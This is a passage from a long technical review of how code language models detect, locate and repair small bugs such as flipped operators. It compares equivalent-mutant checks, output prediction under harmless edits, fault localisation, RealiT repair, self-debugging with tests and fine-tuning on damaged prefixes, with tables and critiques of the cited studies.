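| CodeT5+, fine-tuned | C | 80 of 91 (88%) | 438 of 453 (97%) |

GPT-4 almost always answered "no", meaning not equivalent, much like a checker that treats any difference in the text as a difference in behaviour. It did this in both Java and C, so its accuracy was 85% in Java, where most of the mutants are harmful, and 21% in C, where most are equivalent. Adding three worked examples to the prompt hardly helped.

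Shu and colleagues trained two smaller models, UniXCoder and CodeT5+, further on about half of the mutants. These models did far better, though their true advantage may be smaller than the one in the table. All the mutants come from 19 Java and 18 C programs, and the researchers split them at random, so the training and test halves contain mutants of the same programs. A model could have learned that a certain variable in a certain program never exceeds some limit, which would not help it with a new program.

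One of the researchers sorted 129 wrong verdicts, 103 on Java and 26 on C, into six categories:

| What the model got wrong | Wrong verdicts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects and type conversions | 37 | `fdist` to `--fdist` |
| Relational operators with partly overlapping ranges | 33 | `>=` to `==` |
| Facts established by earlier lines | 32 | a variable that can't be negative |
| Two calculations that always give the same result | 19 | an algebraic identity |
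| Complement confusion | 4 | `>=` to `<` |
| Mirrored operators | 4 | `>=` to `<=` |

In the first example, a C program converts a distance to a whole number, and the mutant also subtracts 1 from the stored distance. The model judged the two versions equivalent.

The `>=` example comes from software that helps aircraft avoid collisions. The original condition requires the vertical separation between two aircraft to be at least a minimum, and the mutant requires it to equal that minimum. The model again answered that nothing had changed. This is the reverse of the mistake GPT-4 usually made. The loop in `total` never reaches the values on which `<` and `!=` disagree, but nothing in the collision software prevents the separation from exceeding the minimum.

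Complement confusion, the flip that Dinh and colleagues used for comparisons, accounts for only 4 of the 129 mistakes. Shu and colleagues don't state how many such flips the test set contained, so the count doesn't give an error rate. It fits the earlier suggestion that a full reversal is easier to spot than a subtler change.

Not every model tends to answer "different". In *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026), the models were on average more accurate on equivalent Python pairs than on pairs that behave differently. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini showed the opposite pattern, correctly judging 93% of the pairs that behave differently and 80% of the equivalent ones. The pairs also include independently written solutions, which differ much more in their text than a program and its mutant do.

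### Harmless edits that upset the answer

To judge whether a change matters, a checker often has to work out what the code does for some input. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, tested this step on its own. They gave nine models a Python program and an input and asked for the output, before and after changes that preserve the program's behaviour. The models had to explain their reasoning, and after a wrong answer most could try again, for up to five rounds.

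The table shows the percentage of programs whose output two models from late 2025 predicted correctly. The programs are 479 contest solutions from the LiveCodeBench benchmark.

| Change | Example | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| Renamed variable | `sum` to `uoWIfiQc` | 98.5 | 68.1 |
| Mirrored comparison | `n % 2 == 0` to `0 == n % 2` | 81.0 | 76.0 |
| Swapped `if` and `else` branches | `if x > 0` to `if not (x > 0)` | 78.3 | 71.4 |
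| `for` loop turned into `while` | | 72.4 | 55.3 |
| Last pass of a loop written out after it | | 29.0 | 29.6 |

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that even the strongest models are fragile, with scores dropping by up to 70 points. The largest drops are probably not real. The percentages count distinct programs, but the paper doesn't give the number of programs each change could apply to. One change writes out a loop's last pass, which is impossible in a program without a loop. If such programs still count in the total, they lower every model's score.

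The scores for the last row support this suspicion. All nine models, from the weakest to the strongest, kept between 24% and 33% of their original score after this change, on both LiveCodeBench and a second benchmark, CRUXEval. This pattern would appear if the change was possible in only about 30% of the programs. If the change had confused the models, it would probably have hurt some much more than others.

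Comparing the two models on the same change avoids the problem, provided they received the same altered programs. GPT-5.2 gave the right output for 98.5% of the programs after a variable was renamed, so renaming must have been possible in at least that many. Gemini 3 was right for 68.1%, so programs where renaming was impossible can't explain its loss of about 30 points. By the same argument, Gemini 3 lost at least 17 points when `for` loops became `while` loops, 7 when branches swapped places and 5 when comparisons were mirrored. This method can't show how much GPT-5.2 lost.

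The mirrored comparison is a harmless control of the kind that the 2023 flipped-operator experiment lacked. The 5 points are a minimum, and predicting output is a different task from completing code, but the result suggests that unusual-looking code can cause some errors even when its meaning is the same.

Gemini 3 may do worse on renamed programs partly because it memorised the originals. LiveCodeBench came out in 2024, so both models may have trained on it, and a program with a random variable name no longer matches the version in the training data. On CRUXEval, renaming lowered Gemini 3's score by about 10 points and did not lower GPT-5.2's.

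The other test with harmless edits is fault localisation, where the model is told that a program is wrong and has to name the faulty line. In *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) inserted single faults into 1,307 Python and Java programs of at least 50 lines. They gave ten models each faulty program with a description of what it should do. They kept only the faults that at least one model found, to exclude programs with unclear descriptions.

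This study includes the boolean flips that Dinh and colleagues and Li and Shin left out. The table shows the percentage of faults that three of the models located:

| Fault | Language | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `&&` and `\|\|` swapped | Python | 20 | 36 | 32 |
| `&&` and `\|\|` swapped | Java | 17 | 52 | 71 |
| Arithmetic operator swapped | Python | 28 | 37 | 33 |
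| Arithmetic operator swapped | Java | 28 | 69 | 32 |

Boolean flips were not consistently harder to find than arithmetic ones, and the results varied in ways that are hard to explain. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found many more boolean flips in Java than its predecessor did, but fewer than half as many arithmetic ones.

For each fault a model had found, Haroon and colleagues then made harmless edits to the program and asked the model to find the fault again. In one program, which places queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, a loop stopped one row too early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the faulty line at first. After the researchers renamed a function to `howManyQueens`, renamed a variable and added a misleading comment, it picked out a correct line instead.

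Across all models and edits, the models missed 78% of the faults they had found before the edits. They still found 29% of those faults when the edit introduced misleading variable names, 26% when it introduced misleading comments, and 20% when it added code that never runs.

The study should have included a second attempt at the unedited program as a control, but it doesn't report one. Suppose a model finds any given fault 30% of the time, more or less by luck. On a second attempt at the same program, it would miss 70% of the faults it found the first time. Most accuracies in the study are between 10% and 40%, so luck could account for a large part of the 78%.

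Luck on the first attempt can't account for all the faults the models later missed, because it would affect the results equally after one edit and after eight, and the models missed more after eight. In Python, they found 43% of the faults again after one edit and 29% after eight. In Java, the figures were 16% and 9%.

A fault's location also affected whether the models found it. Haroon and colleagues inserted faults throughout the programs, but 56% of those the models found were in the first quarter of the lines and only 6% were in the last quarter.

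Frontier models have since improved. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (October 2026) describes their fault localisation in its subtitle as "at the accuracy ceiling". The low percentages above are therefore best read as results for models up to 2025.

### Thinking it through or running the code

Li and Shin allowed only single-token answers, and Shu and colleagues asked for "yes" or "no". A model that has to answer immediately can't trace a loop in writing first, so step-by-step reasoning might help a great deal.

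Changing the prompt helped GPT-4 a little. Under four prompts, Crupi and colleagues compared the model's verdicts with the test results using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of verdicts agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely.

| Prompt for GPT-4 | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Verdict with a reason | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| "Think step by step", then a verdict | 0.21 | 0.10 |
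| A longer prompt for slow, careful judgement | 0.15 | 0.11 |

Even with the best prompt, the model was far from reliable. But these prompts only asked an ordinary model to write out steps, while newer reasoning models learn to do so in training. Shu and colleagues left testing such models for future work.

The reasoning of newer models seems sounder. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska had experts read the explanations that models gave for their correct output predictions on the unaltered LiveCodeBench programs. For Llama 3.2, a small model from 2024, 55% of the correct answers rested on flawed reasoning, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. The study didn't test the models without written reasoning, so its results don't show how much the written steps contributed.

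Running the code can prove that a change is harmful, because one differing output is enough, but matching outputs are much weaker evidence that a change is harmless. For example, if `!=` replaces `<` in the version of `total` that adds up every second number, the function still gives the right answer for every list of even length, including `[]` and `[5, 7]`. Only a list of odd length exposes the bug. A model that has understood the loop can suggest such a list, and a single run then confirms the bug.

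A compiler can sometimes prove that a change is harmless. Shu and colleagues tested a technique that compiles both versions with optimisation and compares the machine code. If the machine code is identical, both versions behave the same way, and with standard scoring every mutant that the technique called equivalent was equivalent. However, it misses equivalent mutants that compile to different instructions, and it needs code that compiles, which many of the benchmark's programs did not. Shu and colleagues suggest running the compiler first and using a model for the remaining cases.

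In real projects there is often no original version to compare with. A flipped operator then becomes a logic bug, where the program runs without crashing but breaks a rule its developers intended. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find such bugs and shows that the simplest methods worked best.

False alarms are also harder to count in a live project than on a benchmark, where the researchers know which programs are correct. In a live project, researchers usually compare a model's reports with the list of bugs that the maintainers have fixed, but according to *PROBE* (2026), frontier coding agents find different bugs from those. A report that matches no known fix could be a false alarm or a real bug that nobody has noticed yet.

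## How much can be repaired around the model, without retraining it?

A margin score can point to the flipped operator, and a checker can reject the finished program, but neither can fix the code. Dinh and colleagues tested three simple methods for producing working code. The best raised CodeGen-2B's pass@1 on flipped prefixes from 3.1% to 24.9%, still less than half of the 54.9% the model reaches after a reference prefix. All three methods also make results worse when the prefix is correct.

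### Discard, repair or rewrite

One HumanEval function compares two strings of 0s and 1s and should write 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. With simplified code, a flipped prefix looks like this:

```python
def string_xor(a, b):
    def xor(i, j):
        if i != j:          # flipped from i == j
            return '0'      # the prefix ends here
```

CodeGen-2B typically continues with `else: return '1'`, which is right after `==` and wrong after `!=`.

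The crudest remedy is to discard the partial code and let the model start again from the description, as in the no-prefix condition of the earlier tables. This removes the flipped operator, but also everything else the programmer wrote.

Another option is to let the model finish the function as usual and then repair the program. A separate repair model called RealiT looks for one wrong token in the whole program and replaces it. In `string_xor`, RealiT changed `!=` back to `==`, which made the program correct.

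The last method deletes the line with the highest margin score, has InCoder-6B fill the gap, and then has the original model continue the code. In the function that looks for two close numbers, InCoder replaced `if i == j:` with `if i != j and abs(a - b) < threshold:`. CodeGen-2B then only had to add the two `return` lines.

The table gives pass@1 in percent. Dinh and colleagues assumed that something had already raised the alarm, so each method runs on every prefix.

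| Bugs | Model | Unaided | Discard | Rewrite first | Repair afterwards | Reference prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped operators | CodeGen-350M | 0.7 | 4.7 | 14.1 | 22.5 | 43.0 |
| Flipped operators | CodeGen-2B | 3.1 | 9.3 | 24.9 | 23.6 | 54.9 |
| Flipped operators | CodeGen-16B | 4.4 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 24.1 | 68.9 |
| Flipped operators | InCoder-1B | 0.5 | 3.9 | 9.1 | 22.7 | 41.1 |
| Flipped operators | InCoder-6B | 1.0 | 6.9 | 16.4 | 25.2 | 50.6 |
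| Contest bugs | CodeGen-350M | 2.4 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 27.6 |
| Contest bugs | CodeGen-2B | 4.3 | 8.6 | 7.2 | 4.7 | 37.8 |
| Contest bugs | CodeGen-16B | 8.0 | 17.6 | 9.7 | 7.7 | 49.4 |
| Contest bugs | InCoder-1B | 1.2 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 24.1 |
| Contest bugs | InCoder-6B | 1.8 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 3.0 | 32.3 |

On flipped operators, repairing the code afterwards works far better than the other methods for the three weakest models, and about as well as rewriting first for the other two. On contest bugs, discarding the prefix works best for every model.

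Discarding the prefix also improves fastest as the model gets better. With flipped operators, it rises from 4.7% for CodeGen-350M to 20.2% for CodeGen-16B, while repair afterwards stays between 22.5% and 25.2% for all five models. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested later models on HumanEval. From the description alone, GPT-4o solved 92.1% of the problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 94.5%. The 107 problems with a flip are harder than the rest (their solutions average 8.2 lines, against 2.9), but models this strong would probably lose little by discarding the prefix. That only works when the description is complete, and in everyday programming the existing code is often most of the specification.

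### Why RealiT suits flipped operators

*Can we learn from developer mistakes?* (Richter, 2022) trained a repair model, RealiT, on mistakes much like a flipped operator. The training data came from more than 360,000 Python functions on GitHub, with up to 100 mutants of each. The mutations swapped one variable for another, replaced an operator with another of the same type, added or dropped a negation, or changed a small constant. RealiT was trained to tell the mutants from the originals, find the changed token and restore it. It was then trained on 33,000 real bug fixes.

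For every position l in a program and every replacement token r, RealiT computes

P(l, r | program) = P(l | program) × P(r | l, program)

One of the positions RealiT can choose means "no bug", so it can either leave the program unchanged or replace a single token. Undoing a flipped operator takes one replacement.

In Richter's tests, RealiT found and correctly repaired 67.1% of new mutants, but only 39.0% of 2,028 real one-token bugs. Locating the real bugs was harder than choosing the right token, since RealiT located only 44.2% of them but chose the right token for 73.5% when given the location.

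These figures roughly predict how often repair after completion succeeds. RealiT changes only one token, so a repair succeeds only if the completion would have worked with the original operator. In the earlier swap test, 40.8% of CodeGen-2B's completions and 31.6% of CodeGen-350M's met this condition. If RealiT repairs 67.1% of the flips, the scores should be about 27% and 21%. The measured scores are 23.6% and 22.5%.

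Repairing the program after the model completes it works better with longer prefixes. Dinh and colleagues suspect that a long prefix keeps the model closer to the reference solution, so the finished program looks more like the code RealiT learned from. Rewriting the prefix before completion works better when the flipped operator comes late in the function.

### Why the ranking reverses on contest bugs

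A single replacement often can't fix a contest draft. In the plural-noun program, the variable `s` has to become the string `"s"`, but RealiT only accepts replacements of the same type, so it can't make that change even if it finds the right token.

The completion itself is a bigger obstacle. In the swap test, only 4.6% of the completions CodeGen-2B wrote for rejected drafts worked when attached to the accepted half, so even a perfect repair of the prefix after completion would usually leave the program broken. Repair after completion scores about the same, at 4.7%. For CodeGen-350M, the swap test gives 2.5% and repair after completion gives 2.3%.

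Rewriting before the completion exists avoids this limit, but it replaces only one line and picks the right one in just 53% of contest prefixes. Discarding removes every mistake, regardless of their number or position. That is why it does best on contest bugs, though it scores only 8.6% there with CodeGen-2B.

### What if the tool knew which line was wrong?

To separate finding the faulty line from rewriting it, Dinh and colleagues also told InCoder which line to rewrite, which they identified by comparing the flipped prefix with the reference prefix. CodeGen-2B's score rose from 24.9% to 29.6%, so knowing the line closed only 4.7 of the 30 points between rewriting first and the reference prefix. The weaker models gained more, with InCoder-6B rising from 16.4% to 28.5%.

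The remaining 25 points come from InCoder writing a whole new line, which may be wrong or may be one that the model then fails to continue correctly. Restoring the original operator would bring back the reference prefix and the full 54.9%. A narrower tool that tried the opposite of each operator on the suspicious line could perhaps recover more of the flips, but it wouldn't fix other kinds of mistakes.

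With contest bugs, rewriting the first line that differs between the two drafts lowered CodeGen-2B's score from 4.3% with no help to 3.3%. The first line that differs isn't always the one with the mistake.

*Coding in a Bubble?* allows a similar comparison with newer models. Its bug-free condition replaced each bug with a placeholder that the model had to fill. With this change, GPT-4o's score rose from 53.2% to 68.7%, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 53.2% to 71.1%. Both models could therefore often write the right code for a spot that they failed to correct when wrong code was already there. Part of the gain may come from the placeholder also showing the model where to look.

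### The price when nothing is wrong

An editor doesn't know in advance whether a prefix contains a mistake, so a remedy has to leave correct code alone. The table shows CodeGen-2B's scores on the flipped-operator benchmark when Dinh and colleagues applied the methods to reference prefixes as well. The last column gives the share of prefixes that must contain a flip for the method to do better than no remedy.

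| Method | Flipped prefix | Reference prefix | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 3.1 | 54.9 | – |
| Rewrite first | 24.9 | 49.6 | 20% |
| Repair afterwards | 23.6 | 27.7 | 57% |
| Discard | 9.3 | 9.3 | 88% |

Rewriting first gains 21.8 points on a flipped prefix and loses 5.3 on a correct one. If p is the share of flipped prefixes, rewriting first helps on average when 21.8p > 5.3(1 − p), which means p must be above about 20%.

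Repairing the code after completion looked nearly as good as rewriting the prefix first, but it halves the score on correct prefixes. Richter had already found that RealiT raised a false alarm on 29.5% of the functions in a set of presumably bug-free code. If RealiT had broken correct programs at that rate, the score would have fallen from 54.9% to about 39%. It fell to 27.7%, so RealiT broke about half of them. For CodeGen-350M, the score after repair is 22.2% with the original operator and 22.5% with the flipped one, so the programmer's choice of operator now makes almost no difference to the score.

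If 7% of lines are wrong, as estimated earlier, a five-line prefix would contain at least one mistake 1 − 0.93⁵ = 30% of the time, and rewriting it first would help on balance. If the rate is 0.15%, Ray and colleagues' figure for finished projects, under 1% of such prefixes would contain a mistake, and every method in the table would do more harm than good.

A threshold on the margin score, below which the tool leaves the prefix alone, reduces the damage. Dinh and colleagues report the effect for CodeGen-2B on contest bugs only:

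| Threshold | Buggy prefix | Reference prefix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (always intervene) | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| 0.3 | 7.1 | 14.6 |
| 0.9 | 7.2 | 37.0 |
| 1 (never intervene) | 4.3 | 37.8 |

At a threshold of 0, both scores equal those from discarding the prefix. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lowers the score on buggy prefixes by 1.4 points and raises the score on correct ones by 28.4, which is clearly worthwhile. Going from 0.9 to 1 lowers the buggy-prefix score by another 2.9 points and raises the correct-prefix score by only 0.8, so it makes sense only if fewer than about 22% of prefixes are buggy. Many flipped operators would still trigger the tool at 0.9, such as the `==` with a margin of 0.94 in the earlier example.

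### Choosing among several completions

Instead of editing the code, a tool can ask for several completions and pick one. Guo and colleagues tested three ways of doing this on their Java bugs, where the model has to write a line that a programmer once got wrong:

- **Majority voting** picks the completion whose text is most similar to the others.
- **Prompted choice** shows a language model all the candidates and asks which is best.
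- **A selection model** scores each candidate for defects. Guo and colleagues trained it on 103,585 Java patches.

The candidates came from seven models at the same temperature. Among chosen completions that resembled either the historical bug or its fix, the share closer to the fix, averaged over all temperatures, was 51.0% for voting, 48.9% for the prompted choice and 47.5% for the selection model. All three are close to the even split that the models produced without selection.

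At a temperature of 0.1, voting chose 180 correct and 189 buggy lines, while GPT-3.5 alone wrote 217 correct and 185 buggy ones. The selection model reached 58.0% at a temperature of 1.5, but with that much randomness, only 119 of 546 completions resembled either the correct or the buggy version.

Voting can only amplify a tendency the candidates already have toward the fix or the bug. If each of seven models independently writes the fix 51% of the time and the bug otherwise, the majority is right about 52% of the time. In practice, the models learned from much of the same public code and probably share many errors, which makes voting even less effective.

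### When a reliable test exists

A trusted test removes much of the uncertainty, because a failure identifies an input on which the program is wrong. In a 2025 study of self-debugging, Chen and colleagues had four models write programs and run them on either the benchmark's tests or tests the model had written. After a failure, the model received the input, the expected output and the actual output, then revised its program. The table shows the percentage of programs that pass HumanEval+ after up to two revisions. HumanEval+ has 80 times as many tests as HumanEval.

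| Model | First attempt | After trusted tests | After self-written tests | Self-written test sets with no wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 92.1 | 85.4 | 59.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 94.5 | 79.3 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 81.7 | 67.1 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.7 | 84.1 | 75.6 | 44.5 |

Trusted tests helped every model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failure rate fell from 11.0% to 5.5%. The models wrote these programs themselves, with no injected flip, but a tool could run the same repair loop on a program completed from a flipped prefix.

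Agents that can open and edit files and run commands have tackled bugs closer to flipped operators. The training set *SWE-smith* (2025) creates bugs in real Python projects partly by fixed rules, one of which changes an operator. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) gave agents such bugs along with a report that a language model had written from the failing tests. GPT-5 fixed 77.5% of them, Claude Sonnet 4 65.9% and GPT-4o 29.4%. The set also contains functions that a language model rewrote, and there are no separate figures for operator changes.

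The same agents did worse on bugs that arose by accident, when another agent broke an existing test while adding a feature. GPT-5 fixed 53.4% of these and Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 41.4%. The changes that caused these bugs were about seven times as long as those in SWE-smith, so a score on small injected bugs probably overstates how well an agent handles everyday ones.

*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) measured how much test feedback helps an agent fix real test failures. The agent solved 28.5% of the failures without test results and 43.9% when it could see the test results for its fix. With five attempts, at least one succeeded for 61.0% of the failures. If each attempt had an independent 43.9% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 94% of the time. So the agent consistently gets most of the remaining failures wrong, and more attempts won't help much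 with those.

Passing the tests doesn't prove that a fix is right. *ASAD* (2026), a system that chooses among specialised debugging agents, produced 277 fixes that passed the tests for the Java bugs in Defects4J, but only 223 of them, about four in five, were correct. On DebugBench, a set of programs with deliberately inserted bugs, the system fixed 71.6% to 77.9%, depending on the underlying model. The same models fixed 52.7% to 58.9% with a plain prompt.

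### When no reliable test exists

Letting the model write its own tests when the programmer has none lowered the score of every model in the table above. The cause is again base rates. About 43% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's test sets contain at least one wrong expected answer. Out of 100 programs, 89 are correct, and if the mistakes in the tests are unrelated to the programs, 38 or 39 of those would fail a faulty test. Only 11 programs are wrong, so nearly four in five alarms would be false, and each would prompt the model to "fix" a correct program.

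Chen and colleagues found more false alarms than real ones on these easy problems. On harder contest problems, more of the programs are wrong, so a failure is more likely to be real, and GPT-4o improved from 46.0% to 49.1% when told only whether its program had passed. They also tried showing models the values of variables while the program ran, without an expected answer. This avoids misleading verdicts, but after two rounds scores on the larger test sets had changed by only −1.8 to +2.6 points.

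Newer agents have the same difficulty with tests they write to reproduce a reported bug. Guo and Liu (2026), in *SWE-Doctor*, found that a test that still fails after a correct fix can mislead the agent. Even a valid test, which fails before the fix and passes after it, helped little or did harm when the agent used it directly. Running several such tests and giving the agent a diagnosis of what happened during the runs worked better. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of hard issues from real software projects, this raised the average success rate by 8.0 to 8.9 points over other agents.

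A model can review the prefix before continuing without any tests, but whether this works may depend on who seems to have written the code. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models treat the same error in their own output and in somebody else's. On average, they had a "blind spot" of 64.5%, which is roughly the share of errors they could correct in somebody else's text but left alone in their own. For Claude Sonnet 4 the figure was 41.4%. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average by 89.3%, which would leave about 7%.

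The benchmark uses mathematical problems, so its figures may not carry over to code, but they suggest a simple change to how editors prompt the model. Plain autocompletion gives the model the programmer's lines as text to continue, much like its own earlier output. An editor could instead present them as the user's code and ask the model to look for mistakes before continuing. None of the experiments on flipped prefixes tested this.

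A reviewer of unfinished code also needs a standard for what counts as wrong. *Parallel Prefix Verification for Speculative Generation* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a model to reject partial solutions only for clear logic errors that would definitely give wrong results, to accept anything that could still lead to a correct program, and to accept when in doubt. By this rule, the prefix ending in `if balance >= 0:` should pass, because adding `continue` can still make the program correct. The rule would prevent many false alarms, but it would also let through most of the flips that a programmer would want to know about. To apply a stricter rule, the reviewer has to guess what the programmer meant.

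The last remedy is to let the model reason for longer before it writes. Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, ran the same model, Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning switched on and off, five times each:

| Tasks | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Typical length of the reasoning, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Pro, writing functions | 71.1 | 76.5 | 3,318 |
| MBPP Pro, writing functions | 68.1 | 69.5 | 2,221 |
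| BugsInPy, repairing real projects | 3.5 | 7.9 | 3,469 |

The gain on MBPP Pro is too small to distinguish from chance. On BugsInPy the score more than doubled, but the model still failed on over 92% of the bugs, even though it was given the faulty function and often the failing test. Other reasoning models that wrote longer traces weren't reliably more accurate.

Huang and colleagues also cut stored reasoning in half and had Qwen3-32B write the answer from the first half alone. They report no significant loss, but scores were lower in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, mostly by one to three points, so the second half probably contributes a little.

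None of these tasks contains a flipped operator in an unfinished prefix. The closest evidence is that DeepSeek-R1 avoided known Java bugs no better than GPT-4. Reasoning is also slow for autocompletion, and *From Completion to Editing* (2026) raises the same objection to multi-step agents.

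## What changes when models are trained on altered code?

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on examples of a particular task. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned code models on prefixes they had deliberately damaged, using the undamaged programs as the correct answers. This raised CodeGen-16B's pass@1 on flipped operators from 17.5% to 33.2% and lowered its score on reference prefixes by less than four points. Most of that gain is possible without fine-tuning, since the original model scores 30.4% when it discards the prefix.

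### Writing the whole function again

Wang and colleagues' models read the description and the prefix, then write the complete program from its first line, so they can copy a line, change it or drop it. They are still trained to predict one token after another, but the target is the original program. In ordinary code, the lines after a wrong operator seldom correct it. Here, a prefix with `balance -= op` always comes with a target that contains `balance += op`, so the model can only predict the target well if it reacts to the mistake. In the paper's example, the fine-tuned CodeGen-2B rewrote the bank balance function with `+=` and completed it correctly.

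To decide how to damage programs, the researchers looked at accepted and rejected contest submissions from 1,000 programmers and settled on seven kinds of change:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Replace an operator with another of the same type | `abs(a - b)` to `abs(a + b)` |
| Rename a variable | `numbers` to `number` |
| Change a number | `m < 59` to `m < 60` |
| Remove a keyword | delete `break` |
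| Turn a loop into a condition | `while True:` to `if True:` |
| Drop part of a condition | `a % i == 0 and b % i == 0` to `a % i == 0` |
| Remove a branch | delete an `elif` and its code |

The operator changes include `and`, `or`, `in` and `is`, which Dinh and colleagues did not change. The replacement also need not be the opposite operator, so `<` may become `<=`.

Wang and colleagues cut each damaged program at a random point after the damage. They also included prefixes of undamaged programs, cut after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the lines, because earlier remedies had worsened results on correct code. The 100,000 training examples contain 53,636 damaged prefixes and 46,364 intact ones. The paper doesn't describe testing whether each change broke its program, so some changes may have been harmless. That should matter little, since the training target is the original program either way.

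In the simpler version of the method, one-pass generation, the model writes the program once, while in the other it has three rounds. After each round, the method keeps only as many lines of the new program as the programmer's prefix had, and the model starts again from those lines. For the three-round version, the researchers ran the one-pass model on its own training examples, collected the prefixes it produced in each round, and trained it further to turn them into the original programs.

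The counts in this second training set give a rough idea of how well the one-pass model repaired code. Three rounds on 53,636 damaged prefixes make 160,908 rewritten ones, and adding the 46,364 intact prefixes gives the reported total of 207,272. Wang and colleagues count 78,498 of these as clean. If those include all the intact prefixes, then 32,134 of the rewritten ones became clean, which is only 20%, even though the model had trained on these same programs. The paper doesn't explain what counts as clean, and a strict rule would make 20% an underestimate of the repair rate.

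The table shows pass@1 in percent on flipped operators, contest bugs, and two MBPP test sets, one with a single injected mistake and one with two. "Best untrained remedy" is whichever of discarding, rewriting first, and repairing afterwards scored highest on that benchmark.

| Model | Method | Flipped operators | Contest bugs | One mistake | Two mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2B | Best untrained remedy | 24.9 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 6.7 |
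| CodeGen-2B | One pass | 19.2 | 8.1 | 17.4 | 10.4 |
| CodeGen-2B | Three rounds | 20.4 | 9.6 | 19.3 | 14.2 |
| InCoder-6B | Best untrained remedy | 25.2 | 6.4 | 19.2 | 9.1 |
| InCoder-6B | One pass | 25.5 | 7.3 | 21.6 | 18.7 |
| InCoder-6B | Three rounds | 26.8 | 8.8 | 23.3 | 21.3 |
| CodeGen-16B | Best untrained remedy | 30.4 | 28.2 | 35.6 | 35.6 |
| CodeGen-16B | One pass | 31.3 | 29.1 | 37.2 | 34.9 |
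| CodeGen-16B | Three rounds | 33.2 | 31.2 | 39.1 | 37.1 |
| StarCoder | Best untrained remedy | 35.4 | 29.9 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| StarCoder | One pass | 36.1 | 30.1 | 41.8 | 41.0 |
| StarCoder | Three rounds | 37.8 | 31.8 | 43.9 | 42.6 |

Three rounds beat one pass in all 16 comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.8 points. But the three-round models also had more training, and no experiment in the paper separates the effect of extra training from that of extra attempts.

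Wang and colleagues write that their models consistently outperform the baselines, but CodeGen-2B is an exception on flipped operators. The untrained model scores 24.9% with rewriting first, while the fine-tuned model scores only 20.4% after three rounds. This comparison may be unfair to the fine-tuned model, because the untrained scores are probably the 2023 ones, from runs at a lower temperature.

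For the two largest models, the best remedy that needs no training is always to discard the prefix. Fine-tuning beats it by 1.5 to 3.5 points, a small gain for 100,000 training examples. The MBPP results probably favor fine-tuning the most, because the training data included 875 other problems from the same collection.

The fine-tuned models still miss many flips. If the three-round CodeGen-16B corrected every flipped operator, its pass rate would be about the same as on reference prefixes, 59.7%. Its actual pass rate is 33.2%. Assuming that it passes as often as the unaided model (17.5%) when it misses a flip, it corrects (33.2 − 17.5) / (59.7 − 17.5), or about 37%, of the flips.

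### What else the training buys

Fine-tuning has a much clearer advantage when the prefix is correct. The table shows pass@1 on the flipped-operator benchmark, along with the break-even share from the previous section.

| Model | Method | Flipped prefix | Reference prefix | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2B | No remedy | 3.1 | 54.9 | – |
| CodeGen-2B | Rewrite first | 24.9 | 49.6 | 20% |
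| CodeGen-2B | Three rounds | 20.4 | 52.1 | 14% |
| CodeGen-16B | No remedy | 17.5 | 63.4 | – |
| CodeGen-16B | Rewrite first | 24.5 | 51.5 | 63% |
| CodeGen-16B | Discard | 30.4 | 30.4 | 72% |
| CodeGen-16B | Three rounds | 33.2 | 59.7 | 19% |

Even for CodeGen-2B, the fine-tuned model is the better choice unless more than about 36% of the prefixes contain a flip. For CodeGen-16B, the fine-tuned model is better than the two remedies in the table that involve no training, however many prefixes contain a flip.

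The fine-tuned models also stay closer to the programmer's code. A model that discards the prefix may solve the problem with different names and a different algorithm. In the bank balance example, it renamed `below_zero` to `neg_balance`, which would break any other code that calls the function. Wang and colleagues compared the correct programs from both methods with the reference solutions using BLEU, which measures textual overlap. The fine-tuned CodeGen-16B scored higher on all four benchmarks. The researchers note, however, that users generally don't expect an assistant to overwrite their code at all.

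A second mistake hurts the untrained remedies that edit code far more than it hurts the fine-tuned model. With InCoder-6B, rewriting first falls from 11.2% with one mistake to 6.2% with two, and repairing afterwards falls from 19.2% to 4.9%. Three rounds of the fine-tuned model fall only from 23.3% to 21.3%. RealiT makes a single replacement, so it usually can't fix a second mistake.

RealiT also has trouble with missing code, because there is no wrong token to find. Its scores with CodeGen-2B were exceptionally low for removed keywords, dropped conditions and removed branches. A model that writes the whole program can restore a missing `break`. Being able to rewrite the whole program matters less for a flipped operator, where the problem is one wrong token.

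### Detectors that learn from artificial bugs

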